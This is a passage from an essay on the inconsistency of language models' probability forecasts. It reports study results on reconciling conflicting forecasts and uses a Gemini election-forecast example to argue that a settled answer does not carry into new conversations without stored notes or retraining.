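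On 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, the system cut the Brier score by 9.3 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7 per cent. When the researchers had a language model without the special training reconcile the forecasts, it removed every conflict, but the Brier score got 4 per cent worse.

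That last result shows that a model can notice a conflict without settling it well. A capable model can easily produce numbers that fit together, but they may be worse than the ones it started with. Kotawala (2026) similarly found that three simple repairs for conflicts between separate calls each failed or made things worse: retrieving more information, prompting the model about the full set of possible outcomes, and having another model combine the answers.

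Not all of the gain in accuracy comes from reconciliation. Averaging ten of GPT-5.1's forecasts for the same question, with no related questions, cut the Brier score by 6.6 per cent, though it removed only about half of the inconsistency. The smaller model also learned from the outcomes of past events, which could improve its forecasts in other ways. It ran with its thinking mode off, so the study shows the value of reading another model's reasoning but does not test whether longer reasoning by the reconciling model would help. Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) mentions a result in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

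In both repair systems, software outside the forecasting model finds the related questions and brings the answers together. The argument for reconciliation depends on the model doing both through its own recall.

### A settled answer in a new conversation

Suppose that in a third conversation a user shows Gemini its two election forecasts, 50 per cent for a Democrat and 55 per cent for anyone else. Gemini reasons at length, works out that they can't both be right, and finds that the first forecast ignored the chance of an independent winning. It revises them to 47 and 53 per cent. Gemini has now reconciled the two beliefs for a good reason, although it needed the user's help to recall them. If the user asks again ten minutes later, Gemini will probably repeat the new answer because it is still in the context.

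The user then opens a fourth conversation and asks only for the probability that a Democrat wins. The weights haven't changed and the context is the same as in the first conversation, so the probabilities of its answers must be the same too. If Gemini would have answered 50 per cent in 80 out of 100 such conversations before it settled the contradiction, it will still do so in about 80 out of 100 afterwards. The contradiction therefore returns, however good the reasoning in the third conversation was.

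The settled answer could persist if software stored it as a note and added it to later contexts, much as Filbry and colleagues recommend for AI systems that do science. It could also persist if further training changed the model's weights. Kim and colleagues used such training to reduce the drift between a model's repeated answers.

Without either, Gemini has to work out the same answer again. A model that can calculate the probabilities in ProteinWorld will do so reliably, but there is no such calculation for the 2028 election. Gemini would have to account for the independent candidate again, even though the question about a Democrat does not mention one.
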